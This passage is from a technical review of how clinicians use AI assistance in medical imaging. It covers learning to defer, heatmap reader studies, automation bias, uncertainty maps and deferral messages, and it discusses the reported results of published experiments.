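$$r^i = \arg\max_{j} f_j(x^i), \qquad \hat{y}^i = \begin{cases} \text{the network's label} & \text{if } r^i = 0, \\ \text{expert } r^i\text{'s label} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

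During training, the score for an expert rises at pixels the expert labelled correctly and falls at the others. Another loss term encourages neighbouring pixels to be assigned together, since nobody could review thousands of scattered pixels.

They compared the system with the same segmentation network working alone and with PatchCorr, which sends the most uncertain square patches to the same expert. PatchCorr had the same review budget. The results below are Dice scores, a measure of overlap with the reference outline where 100 is perfect:

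| Structure | Network alone | PatchCorr | DeferredSeg, one expert | DeferredSeg, three experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prostate | 86.2 | 92.2 | 97.1 | – |
| Liver tumour | 59.2 | 65.4 | 91.0 | 81.8 |
| Stomach | 90.7 | 89.8 | 96.7 | 96.7 |

For the left kidney and the spleen, Tian and colleagues report that the expert and the network together did better than either alone, even though the expert was less accurate overall than the network.

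The experts in these tests were synthetic, however, and all three were more accurate at the boundary of a structure than inside it. The single expert was right on 98% of boundary pixels but only 92% of interior ones. In contrast, nearly all the disagreement between the two people who traced the retinal vessels was at the edges. The synthetic experts were therefore most reliable where real experts are likely to be least reliable, which probably inflates the gains.

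Tian and colleagues also tested the system on three further collections, using outlines that real clinicians had already drawn. In two of them, the reference outline was a consensus that included the same clinicians' work, which favours deferring to them. All the clinicians had drawn their outlines without seeing which pixels the system would defer, so the tests can't show how well someone would correct a small region picked out by the software.

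## Studies of clinicians who were shown heatmaps

Reader studies measure what clinicians do after seeing a highlighted region, which tests on stored images can't show. In these studies, clinicians diagnose a set of images with different kinds of AI assistance. The studies in this section used heatmaps, boxes and other explanations of the AI's answer, not maps of regional confidence. They are still relevant because a clinician would have to use such a map in much the same way, by looking at the highlighted region and deciding whether to accept the model's answer.

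### What a reader study measures

A full reader study compares clinicians working alone, with the AI's answer, and with both the answer and an explanation. The effect of the explanation is the difference between the last two. Researchers may also record how long each case takes and ask clinicians how much they trust the system.

Average accuracy can be misleading, so many researchers include some wrong advice on purpose and count how often clinicians agree with it. Let $a$ be the share of cases where the AI is right, $r_1$ the rate at which clinicians agree with correct advice, and $r_0$ the rate at which they agree with wrong advice. If there are only two possible answers, rejecting wrong advice gives the right one, so

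$$\text{accuracy} = a\,r_1 + (1-a)(1-r_0).$$

Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time, and adding heatmaps raises clinicians' agreement with it from 85% to 90% when it is right and from 40% to 45% when it is wrong. Their accuracy rises from 82.5% to 86.5%, and the study would probably report that heatmaps help. But the clinicians agree more often without being any better at telling good advice from bad. If the AI's accuracy is $a$, raising both agreement rates by $\delta$ changes the clinicians' accuracy by $\delta(2a-1)$, which is a gain whenever the AI is right more than half the time.

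This is still harmful, because the clinician is there to catch the AI's mistakes and now catches fewer of them. In 1,000 cases, the AI makes 100 mistakes, and the clinicians accept 45 of them instead of 40. If the five additional mistakes are missed cancers, the extra correct answers may not make up for them. The gain can also disappear in a deferral system. If the AI is right on only 40% of the deferred cases, the same heatmaps lower accuracy from 70% to 69%.

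It therefore helps to separate trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is what a clinician does with the advice. Reliance is appropriate when clinicians accept correct advice and reject wrong advice, so a good explanation should raise $r_1$ and lower $r_0$. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* uses the term "calibrated trust" for a similar goal, in which clinicians neither follow the AI blindly nor dismiss it by reflex. A questionnaire about how much clinicians trust the system can't show whether they have achieved this.

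Automation bias is a person's tendency to follow a machine's suggestion when it is wrong. A doctor who agrees with wrong advice might have made the same mistake alone, so only a comparison with unaided readings can show whether the advice caused the error.

### A biased model whose heatmaps highlighted bone

In a study published in JAMA in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether heatmaps would protect clinicians from a bad model. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the main numbers. 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of real patients with respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays, and judged whether the patients had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

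Each clinician saw nine cases between April 2022 and January 2023, according to The Hospitalist. Of these clinicians, 226 were randomly assigned to see heatmaps with the AI's predictions, and 231 to see the predictions alone. AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024) reports that six of the predictions each clinician saw came from an AI.

Some predictions came from reasonably accurate models. Others came from models that the researchers had deliberately trained to be biased, such as one that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted features that change with age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. Unaided accuracy was about 73%, and the AI changed it as follows:

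| | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasonably accurate model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.0 points |

The last figure follows from a report by Healthcare Dive that the heatmaps recovered 2.3 points of the loss, which was not statistically significant.

Clinicians with heatmaps did slightly better in both rows, so this experiment gives no sign that heatmaps did harm. But heatmaps offset only about a fifth of the harm from the biased model's advice, and even that may be chance. If the numbers are accurate, AI assistance without heatmaps would do more harm than good once about 20% of the advice was as bad as the biased model's. With heatmaps, the threshold would be about 33%.

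*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* says that a model focusing on the wrong part of the image should be an immediate warning sign. Here the heatmaps highlighted areas outside the lungs but still gave clinicians little protection. Jabbour's explanation is that a clinician has to understand both the heatmap itself and what it means. A highlighted collarbone doesn't show that the model is estimating the patient's age. Heatmaps also often highlight areas outside the relevant anatomy even when the model is right, so a doctor could reasonably ignore some stray colour.

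This result weakens the argument that clinicians can use heatmaps to spot a shortcut, even one with a clear location. It doesn't refute the argument, because the participants were not specialist radiologists and a chest drain is easier to recognise than low bone density. The experiment is also several years old, and clinicians who have used AI more since then may react differently.

### Boxes compared with example images

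In 2022, another experiment compared the effects of two kinds of explanation on 220 US physicians, 132 in radiology and 88 in internal or emergency medicine. Three quarters were residents. Each read eight chest X-rays and then saw advice from a simulated AI, which was correct for six of the X-rays and wrong for two.

One group saw local explanations, which were boxes around the regions that supposedly led to the diagnosis. The other saw global explanations, here a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis for comparison. Radiologists prepared both by hand to imitate a very good AI, so the boxes were more precise than most real heatmaps.

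| | Boxes | Example images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy with correct advice | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy with wrong advice | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Time on correct advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Time on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

The boxes had a clear advantage over example images when the advice was correct. When it was wrong, the difference was not significant, but the experiment had too few readings to rule out substantial harm from the boxes. The published standard errors for the two accuracies under wrong advice, about 1 percentage point, are too small. They seem to be based on all 1,735 readings in the experiment, although only 191 readings combined boxes with wrong advice and 238 combined example images with it. With the right group sizes, and treating the readings as independent, the effect of boxes compared with example images could be anywhere from about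 −11 to +6 percentage points. This problem doesn't affect the study's significance tests, which used a separate statistical model.

When the advice was wrong, about three quarters of the diagnoses were wrong. We don't know how much of this was automation bias, because the physicians never gave a diagnosis before seeing the advice and may have got many of these cases wrong without it. Even when the AI correctly reported a rib fracture in one case, only 64% of physicians shown boxes and 46% of those shown example images got it right. The study also had no group that saw the AI's answer without an explanation, so the results don't show that boxes are better than no explanation.

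The researchers also measured what they call simple trust, which is how quickly physicians aligned their diagnosis with the advice. It was higher with boxes, whether the advice was right or wrong. They interpret this as reliance without checking, and warn that boxes could increase overreliance. The measure may exaggerate this reliance. Reading a box takes less time than comparing two X-rays, so a physician who checked the advice just as carefully could still agree faster.

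The type of explanation did not significantly change how useful the physicians found the advice or how confident they were in their diagnosis, so a survey alone would not have revealed the 7.5-point difference in accuracy when the advice was correct.

The AI also stated a confidence between 65% and 94%. When its advice was correct, physicians who weren't radiologists did better with boxes than with example images only if the stated confidence was high, while radiologists did so only if it was low. The researchers had drawn tighter boxes for the high-confidence cases, so the stated confidence, the tightness of the boxes or both could explain these results.

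### When a plausible heatmap supports a wrong answer

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when a heatmap highlights a sensible region but the AI's answer is wrong, or a strange region when the answer is right. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each read 80 X-rays in four blocks of 20. One block showed the AI's answer alone, and the others added a Grad-CAM heatmap, a written explanation, or both.

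The heatmaps and texts came from a real network, and Kayser and colleagues chose the cases so that it was right 70% of the time. Three experienced radiologists rated how much correct clinical information each explanation contained, on a scale from 1 to 7. Dividing the explanations at the middle of these ratings gives four situations:

| | Lower-rated explanation | Higher-rated explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
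| AI wrong | Revealing: the explanation exposes the mistake | Misleading: it makes the mistake look right |
| AI right | Confusing: it casts doubt on a correct answer | Convincing: it supports a correct answer |

Across all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four kinds of assistance, but the effects varied by situation. In the misleading and confusing situations, heatmaps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. In the revealing and convincing ones, heatmaps and text together raised it by 6.3 points over the AI's answer alone and by 4.5 points over heatmaps alone.

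These figures imply that heatmaps alone produced a gain of about 1.8 points when they matched the correctness of the advice, and that they would need to match it in roughly three quarters of cases to break even. The paper also reports 4.3 points for what seems to be the same comparison as the 6.3. If 4.3 is correct, heatmaps alone produced no gain.

This suggests that better localization does not always make a heatmap safer. Many wrong answers may come with misleading maps in practice, since Chapagai and colleagues' heatmaps looked just as sensible for false positives. Trimming the highlighting, as SegX does, could turn a revealing map into a misleading one.

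When the AI was wrong, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with written explanations than with heatmaps. If the text was also highly rated, they were 10.1% more likely to agree with the wrong answer than if they had no explanation. Yet they liked text best and ranked heatmaps last, slightly below no explanation. They also judged the AI with heatmaps to be 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the two were equally accurate.

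Readings also took longer with explanations. The average reading took 36.0 seconds without an explanation, 39.6 with a heatmap and 43.1 with a heatmap and text. The extra 3.6 seconds for a heatmap adds up to about an hour per 1,000 X-rays, which would be worthwhile only if the heatmaps improved the decisions.

The study didn't test cases where the AI missed disease. For every X-ray, the AI suggested one finding and the participant decided whether it was there, so all of the AI's mistakes were false alarms. The results can't show what a clinician would do with an empty heatmap over an undetected nodule, or whether a bright patch in one lung would draw attention away from a nodule in the other. Kayser and colleagues also chose cases to cover the whole range of explanation ratings, so the four situations may occur more or less often in a hospital than in the study.

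### Skin lesions and eye tracking

Dermatologists usually know where the lesion is, because it is the subject of the photograph, so a useful explanation has to identify what makes it suspicious. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, tested an AI that explains its diagnoses more as a dermatologist would. *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* cites the increase in the 116 participating clinicians' trust and confidence as a reason to use such systems in future care.

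That conclusion requires evidence that clinicians became more likely to reject the AI's wrong diagnoses. Trust and confidence could rise because clinicians understood the AI better, but they could also rise because the explanations sounded like a colleague's.

A follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, measured diagnoses and eye movements. Seventy-six dermatologists looked at 16 close-up images of melanomas and moles. Their balanced accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher with an AI that explained its diagnoses than with a standard AI that did not. The gain was statistically significant but small, roughly one more correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists who read all 16 images.

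The dermatologists' eyes stopped at more points when they disagreed with the AI and when the lesion was complex. The researchers interpret these extra fixations as a sign of greater mental effort. This is somewhat reassuring because it suggests that dermatologists who disagreed with the AI examined the case rather than dismissing the advice at a glance. But the cause is unclear. Disagreement may lead people to look more, or a difficult image may cause both the extra looking and the disagreement. The number of fixations also does not show whether the extra looking led to a better diagnosis.

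In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, physicians wore eye trackers while they treated six simulated intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An AI gave them safe or unsafe recommendations, with explanations. Comparing safe with unsafe advice is the right way to study reliance, but the physicians were prescribing fluids and drugs, so we can learn little from the study about how clinicians search an image.

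The most important question about regional signals in radiology is whether they draw attention away from unmarked abnormalities, and eye tracking could answer it. Researchers could mark regions on some chest X-rays and leave others unmarked, then measure how soon radiologists look at an abnormality and how long they spend on the rest of the image. The most informative X-rays would have a marked false alarm in one lung and an unmarked nodule in the other. If radiologists found fewer of those nodules when the false alarm was marked, the marks would be causing harm that might not show up in average accuracy. Skin photographs with a single lesion can't be used for this test because they have no second abnormality to miss.

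### Radiologists who distrusted the maps

In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy*, Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues (2025) asked radiologists what they thought of a model's heatmaps. Distal myopathy is a group of genetic muscle diseases. The model combined a network that processes the whole MRI image with another that processes small patches, and it classified about 95% of images correctly in cross-validation.

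Seven radiologists took part, mostly residents and clinical researchers with one to nine years of experience. They marked the areas they considered relevant on five images, which a senior radiologist had also outlined. The researchers then measured the share of each heatmap's highlighting that fell inside the marked areas:

| Comparison | Average share inside |
| --- | --- |
| Heatmap, against the senior radiologist's outline | 0.30 |
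| Heatmap, against each of the seven radiologists' markings | 0.03 to 0.41 |
| The seven radiologists' markings, against the senior radiologist's outline | 0.48 to 0.97 |

Even the 0.30 average depends heavily on one image, where the share was 0.80. The other four average 0.17. The radiologists also disagreed with each other. On that same image, the share ranged from zero for one radiologist to 0.84 for another, so the heatmap can't fully explain the low overlap.

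A second measure takes as many top-ranked pixels as the senior radiologist's outline contains, then counts how much of the outline they cover. The heatmaps scored 0.39, higher than five of the seven radiologists. A more likely reason than the article's, which is that the maps highlight the most important spot better than most people do, is that the radiologists marked smaller areas. For example, one placed 97% of the marking inside the outline but scored only 0.25 on coverage, as someone would after marking a small area accurately.

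In written comments, radiologists complained that highlights were "very broad and generic" or fell outside the relevant area. None of the seven radiologists agreed that the maps avoided irrelevant or misleading areas. Five said they distrusted the model, and the other two tended to distrust it.

The radiologists' doubts about the maps were reasonable. When the researchers blurred the most highlighted pixels first, the classifier's output changed by almost the same amount as when they blurred the least highlighted first. The maps may therefore have been poor guides to what the classifier used, as well as to the disease. A radiologist can distrust a map and still trust the classification, but if a poor heatmap leads radiologists to ignore a classifier that is right 95% of the time, adding the heatmap has made the system worse. The study doesn't show whether this would happen, because the radiologists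 rated the maps and did not use them to make diagnoses.

Interviews and comments like these can reveal problems that an accuracy score would miss. One radiologist expected the highlighting to be more symmetrical. Others said a map identified the healthier muscle, which helped them recognise the diseased part. A developer would learn from these comments that the display needs to make clear what its colours mean.

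Comments and interviews can't show how an explanation affects decisions. Kayser and colleagues' participants preferred the kind of explanation that made them accept more wrong answers, and the 220 physicians did not report how the boxes affected them. Opinions also vary a lot between studies. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a survey in which 97 clinicians from several specialties rated Grad-CAM highly for understandability and trust. The seven radiologists may have been unusually critical, or their maps may have been unusually bad. Without measuring decisions, we can't tell which group's attitude would have been better for patients.

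### Why the results differ

Four of the experiments compared an explained AI with the same or a similar AI that gave no explanation:

| Readers | Explanation | Change in accuracy from adding it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 457 hospital clinicians, accurate model | Heatmap | +1.5 points |
| The same clinicians, biased model | Heatmap | +2.3 points, not significant |
| 85 doctors and medical students | Heatmap | No significant difference |
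| 35 neurosurgeons | Heatmap | +0.8 points, not significant |
| 76 dermatologists | Detailed, specific to skin lesions | +2.8 points |

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRIs without AI, then with an AI prediction, then with a heatmap as well. Their accuracy went from 82.5% to 87.7% to 88.5%. If they read the same scans each time, the later scores may partly reflect seeing them again, which would make the last 0.8-point gain even weaker evidence for the heatmap.

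On average, heatmaps add little to the AI's answer. The dermatologists' gain might be larger because their explanation named features a specialist can check, whereas a heatmap only shows a location. But the table has only one such result, and it is not much larger than the others.

More detail can also persuade people of something false, as Kayser and colleagues' written explanations did. In another experiment, a language model's step-by-step reasoning raised physicians' accuracy by 7.2% compared with its standard output. Both results could be correct, because persuasive text helps on average if the model is usually right but makes the remaining mistakes harder to catch.

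Expertise may matter because a specialist can recognise a bad explanation. The most direct comparison comes from the experiment with 220 physicians, where radiologists rated correct advice 1.23 points more useful than wrong advice on a scale from −4 to 4. The other physicians rated it only 0.39 points more useful, so radiologists were apparently better at telling the two apart. An effect of expertise would also fit with the hospital clinicians' difficulty in rejecting the biased model, although no radiologists saw that model's heatmaps for comparison.

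Whether location is useful depends on the task. Part of the difficulty of reading a chest X-ray is finding the abnormality, so a precise box should help more there than a coloured patch on a photograph of a single mole. What researchers count as success also matters. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, doctors judged 20 X-ray cases, first without the AI's annotation and then with it, and said whether they would order a chest CT. According to the paper's title, the AI redirected the use of CT instead of reducing it, so a mark on an image can change which patients get a scan even if the total hardly changes.

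That study's answer options combined the doctor's decision with a judgement about the AI, for instance that the AI had made the doctor drop the CT. The answers therefore partly reflected the doctors' own impressions of how the AI influenced them, and the other experiments suggest that such impressions are unreliable.

The share of wrong advice can change a result even if the clinicians and explanations stay the same. Among the 220 physicians, boxes raised accuracy by 7.5 points over example images when the advice was correct and lowered it by 2.5 points when it was wrong. With 75% correct advice, as in the experiment, the net gain is 5 points. If only 40% of the advice were correct, as it might be among deferred cases, the gain would shrink to 1.5 points. If the effect of wrong advice were also at the pessimistic end of its range, boxes would lower accuracy by about 3 points.

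Clinicians would probably behave somewhat differently with a less reliable AI. Those who noticed frequent mistakes might check more carefully, which would reduce the harm, but they could also reject more correct advice. Kayser and colleagues made the AI wrong on 30% of cases so they could study its mistakes, but a clinician who sees a mistake only once in 50 cases may stop looking for them.

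## Studies of clinicians who were shown uncertainty or told that a case was deferred

Telling clinicians when a model is unsure could make them check its answer more carefully, but it could also make them less careful when no warning appears. Experiments have measured how much wrong AI suggestions mislead clinicians, which is the problem these warnings would have to solve.

### Wrong suggestions in mammography

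In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each one. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, AI right | Correct ratings, AI wrong |
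| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misread most of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong. The table compares readings with right and wrong suggestions, not readings with and without AI, so some of the gap may exist because the images with wrong suggestions were harder to read. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* also cautions that the AI was simulated and that the figures don't transfer directly to practice.

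In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery), inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without the AI and only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. Each percentage comes from just 30 readings. In a mammography study from Milan, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, readers followed deliberately wrong advice in about a third of cases.

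Dratsch suggested in RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy* that showing the probability of each output might reduce automation bias. The egRUE user study gives limited evidence of how well a score works.

### Five experts and nine blood cells

Wang and colleagues showed five medical experts nine images of blood cells. For each image, the experts saw the model's classification and its uncertainty score, and said how much they agreed with the classification. They then saw the egRUE explanation, which highlights the parts of the image that contribute most to the uncertainty, and said whether it raised, lowered or did not change their confidence in the classification.

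There were three images of each of three kinds, so each kind produced 15 responses:

| | Low uncertainty | High uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model right | Explanations tended to raise confidence | Not tested |
| Model wrong | Mixed, with confidence rising in 4 responses | Explanations tended to lower confidence |

Before seeing the explanations, the experts agreed with the wrong classifications in 12 of 30 responses. Wang and colleagues conclude that uncertainty scores alone are not enough to prevent overreliance. But half of those 30 responses were to images with a low uncertainty score, which would encourage agreement. The study doesn't report how many of the 12 came from that half, so the experts may have ignored the score or been misled by it.

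The improvement in confidence is also weak evidence that showing the location of the uncertainty helps. The explanations moved confidence in the right direction where the uncertainty score was already a good guide, but an explanation that only repeated the score in pictures would have done the same. Showing that location helps required a clear benefit where the score was misleading, and the result there was mixed.

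In all four responses where an expert became more confident in a wrong, low-uncertainty classification, the expert said the explanation matched their own sources of uncertainty. This is arguably a warning, although Wang and colleagues present it as context that makes the result look better. An expert who agrees that part of a cell is ambiguous should not become more confident in the model's answer. Kayser and colleagues' misleading heatmaps had a similar effect.

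The missing group, correct classifications with high uncertainty, matters for deferral because a hospital would defer many such cases. If explanations lower clinicians' confidence whenever uncertainty is high, clinicians could abandon correct answers.

A study of five experts can show that experts sometimes accept wrong classifications when they see an uncertainty score, but not how often. The 30 responses came from only five people and six images, and even if they were independent, the plausible range around 40% would be about 25% to 58%. The study also had no group without uncertainty scores, and it didn't ask the experts for a new diagnosis after they saw the explanation.

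### Correcting outlines with an uncertainty map

The closest test of a spatial uncertainty map with clinicians comes from radiotherapy planning, where doctors outline the organs to treat or protect. In *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to auto-segmentation* (Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues, 2025), four experienced oncologists corrected AI outlines of the prostate and rectum where needed for 35 patients. At least four weeks later, they corrected the same original outlines again, this time with a coloured map of the AI's uncertainty, which showed how much ten networks disagreed at each point, from blue for little disagreement to red for a lot.

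With the map, three oncologists' median time per patient fell by 0.7, 1.0 and 2.0 minutes, or between 14% and 33%. The fourth estimated seven minutes both with and without it. The oncologists always did the task without the map first, so some of the reduction may have come from practice or from having seen the patients before. A group that repeated the task without the map would have shown how much.

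Rogowski and colleagues found that the oncologists' editing changed most in the areas of lowest uncertainty, where they edited half as many points of the prostate outlines as before. There was no clear trend for the rectum. The researchers had expected the oncologists to concentrate on areas of high uncertainty.

If the missing edits were unnecessary, this is a real saving. The AI's outlines were good, with a typical overlap of 0.97 to 0.99 with the oncologists' corrected versions, so many of the original edits may have reflected personal preference. The average volume of the prostate outlines also barely changed.

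But some of the missing edits may have been needed. Any two of the ten networks shared eight ninths of their training cases, so all ten could easily make the same mistake, and the map would show that part of the outline as certain. For one patient, an oncologist made substantial corrections to the AI's prostate outline the first time, without the map, and very few the second time, with it. The corrected outlines had overlaps of 0.91 and 0.98 with the AI's outline. Because the study used the AI's own outline as the reference, it can't show which version was better, or whether the reduction in edits was justified or due to automation bias.

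This oncologist described the risk, saying that the coloured area felt like the "allowed" area for editing. The oncologist thought a doctor would need to be very sure before changing anything outside it, and that inexperienced doctors would rarely or never do so. Another oncologist saw no benefit in the map, but worked a minute faster with it and reported lower confidence in the final outlines.

A study could test this directly by planting errors where the map shows little uncertainty, then counting how many of them the oncologists correct with and without the map. Until someone does this, saving a minute or two per patient is a weak reason to adopt the map. The risk of missing errors may be greater in diagnosis, because a radiologist may hardly look at areas of a chest X-ray marked as low in uncertainty, while an oncologist correcting an outline can at least see the whole border.

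### A warning colour or a sliding scale

Rogowski and colleagues used a continuous colour scale, but clinicians may prefer something simpler. Huet-Dastarac, van Acht and colleagues, in *Quantifying and visualising uncertainty in deep learning-based segmentation for radiation therapy*, asked 16 radiation oncologists and therapists to rate ten possible displays from 0 to 5. These were some of the average scores, with higher training scores for displays that needed less training:

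| Display | Overall | Training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outline in green or red | 3.87 | 3.53 |
| Outline coloured on a continuous scale | 3.20 | 2.67 |
| One green or red light for the whole organ | 3.23 | 3.73 |
| One percentage for the whole organ | 1.73 | 2.17 |

Many of the clinicians described themselves as having a "binary mind". They worried that people would interpret the same percentage differently, and some wanted an agreed threshold above which they could trust the model, which would make a continuous display binary again. Several groups preferred a two-step display, with one light for the whole organ and a detailed map only if the light was red. This would also suit deferral, because a map that appears only after the system has deferred a case can't lead clinicians to skip the cases the model is confident about.

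The ratings measure what clinicians liked in example pictures, not how well they worked with them. The binary display was the most popular, but it may not be the safest, because it hides how close each point is to the threshold. If the threshold is 0.20, a point with an uncertainty of 0.19 is the same green as one with 0.01. This could strengthen the impression that only the red parts are open to correction.

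### What to tell the clinician about a deferred case

When a system defers an X-ray, it could show the radiologist only the image, or it could add a notice that the model was unsure, the model's tentative answer, a mark on the region that caused the doubt, or some combination of these.

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) compared the first three options. They asked 198 people recruited online whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Each person judged 80 images, 20 with each kind of message. Participants didn't know that the AI had deferred all 80 images. Its tentative answer was right for half of the images.

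| Message | Participants' accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 58.4% |
| The AI deferred | 61.9% |
| The AI's tentative answer | about 56.5% |
| Both | about 59% |

The last two figures are calculated from the averages that Bondi and colleagues report. People did best when they knew that the AI had deferred but didn't know its answer. Bondi and colleagues suggest that the deferral message made people expect a difficult image and concentrate harder, though the study didn't measure how long anyone looked.

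Showing only the tentative answer raised accuracy by 5.1 points when it was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong. The effects are unequal because people already tended to agree with the AI's correct answers, which left less room for improvement. If $a$ is the share of deferred cases that the AI would get right, showing its answer helps only when

$$5.1\,a > 8.7\,(1-a), \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad a > 0.63.$$

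The AI was right on 57.7% of all the images that the system deferred, so showing its answer would still have done slightly more harm than good. A hospital could make the same calculation, but it would need data from its own clinicians and cases, because Bondi and colleagues don't expect these results to hold for other datasets or levels of expertise. Two wildlife experts who took the same test also did better when they knew that the AI had deferred, but the other effects differed somewhat.

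*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) reports a less reassuring result from a medical experiment. In it, 259 clinicians chose treatments for patients with respiratory failure, the same condition as in the earlier experiment with the biased model. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and six with it. The AI scored the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease separately. For 134 of the clinicians, the system hid its wrong predictions and displayed the message "the model **defers** to you". The other 125 saw every prediction.

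Seeing the AI's predictions lowered treatment accuracy from 62% to 50% when the AI was wrong. Replacing those predictions with the message recovered only part of the lost accuracy. The clinicians also left significantly more conditions untreated than they did without AI, and this effect was strongest among those who had never used AI in their practice.

This kind of change may not show up in accuracy. With the losses used earlier, 100 for a miss and 10 for a false alarm, replacing ten false alarms with ten misses leaves accuracy the same but adds 900 to the total loss. Jabbour and colleagues note that failing to treat a cause of respiratory failure may do more harm than treating one the patient doesn't have.

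It isn't clear why the message led to undertreatment. The clinicians may have taken the missing score as a sign that the condition was absent. They had to tick a box confirming that the AI might or might not have predicted the condition, but people often tick boxes without thinking. Or a visible score for heart failure may have seemed to explain the patient's breathlessness, so they looked less hard for pneumonia. If so, marking one region of an X-ray could also make clinicians look less carefully at the rest of the image.

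These results contradict the usual assumption in deferral simulations that clinicians treat a deferred case as they would if there were no AI. The experiment also favored deferral, because Jabbour and colleagues used the correct diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, and about 89% of the hidden predictions were wrong. A system that used an uncertainty score would hide many more correct predictions.

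The experiment replicates only part of the wildlife study, because no group saw the deferral message together with the tentative answer, and no group had predictions hidden without being told. Neither study tested the fourth option, marking the uncertain region.

Clinicians' beliefs about the mix of cases could also matter. In an article from Diagnostic Imaging (2025), Wolfe, a Harvard professor of ophthalmology and radiology, points out that people miss more abnormalities when abnormalities are rare. If software removed half of a screening programme's mammograms, all of them normal, the share of the remaining mammograms with cancer would rise only from about 0.4% to 0.8%. Radiologists might behave as if it had risen much more. That could make them miss fewer cancers but recall more healthy women, the opposite of the undertreatment that Jabbour and colleagues found.

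### Abnormalities outside the marked region

A mark on an image could cause a radiologist to miss something elsewhere in two ways. The radiologist might spend less time searching the unmarked areas, or might see an abnormality there and dismiss it because the software had not marked it.

There is evidence that marks redirect attention. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support and spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast. Technology Networks' *AI support improves accuracy in breast cancer screening* reports that 12 radiologists read 150 cases, half with cancer. The researchers describe the search as more efficient, which is fair if the AI marks the cancer, but the same change in attention could be harmful if the cancer is elsewhere in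 the breast.

A second eye-tracking experiment looked at cancers that the AI had missed. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers assessed 60 mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial system that marks suspicious regions. For the 14 cancers that the system missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. *Automation bias in action*, a meeting abstract by Taib, Partridge and colleagues on what appears to be the same experiment, gives the readers' median experience as 14 years.

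The changes in eye movements were much smaller. On these cases, the readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without it, and each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds with AI and 0.56 without it. These changes, about 4% to 6%, seem too small to explain why the readers missed so many more cancers. They may have looked at many of the cancers and decided not to report them. In that case, reminding radiologists to search the whole image would not solve the problem.

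Of the healthy cases that the AI wrongly marked, the readers surprisingly cleared more with AI (39%) than without it (21%). In one of these cases, six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area without AI but only two did with it, although the system displayed three marks. The marks had suspicion scores of 10% to 35%, which may have reassured the readers. This suggests that a mark's score can influence readers as much as its position.

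The experiment comes closest to measuring missed findings outside marked regions, but it had only ten readers, the readings with AI always came second, and two thirds of the mammograms showed cancer, far more than in screening. The reported results also don't separate missed cancers in images with a mark elsewhere from those in images with no mark, so they can't show whether a false mark distracts readers or the absence of a mark reassures them.

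Marks improve overall detection only if the gain inside them outweighs the loss outside. Let $m$ be the share of abnormalities that the software marks, $g$ the gain in sensitivity for those and $l$ the loss for the others. Marks help when

$$m\,g > (1-m)\,l, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad m > \frac{l}{g+l}.$$

With the loss of 0.32 from the eye-tracking experiment and an assumed gain of 0.10, the software would have to mark at least 76% of the cancers. This may be harder with uncertainty maps than with cancer detectors, because the maps do not mark abnormalities that the model misses or misclassifies with high confidence.

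Of all these experiments, only the egRUE study showed clinicians which parts of an image made a classification uncertain, and it is far too small to establish whether this helps them review cases. A rough calculation shows what an adequate experiment would need. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in sensitivity from 80% to 85%, the number of readings of diseased images in each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.80 \times 0.20 + 0.85 \times 0.15)}{0.05^2} \approx 900,$$

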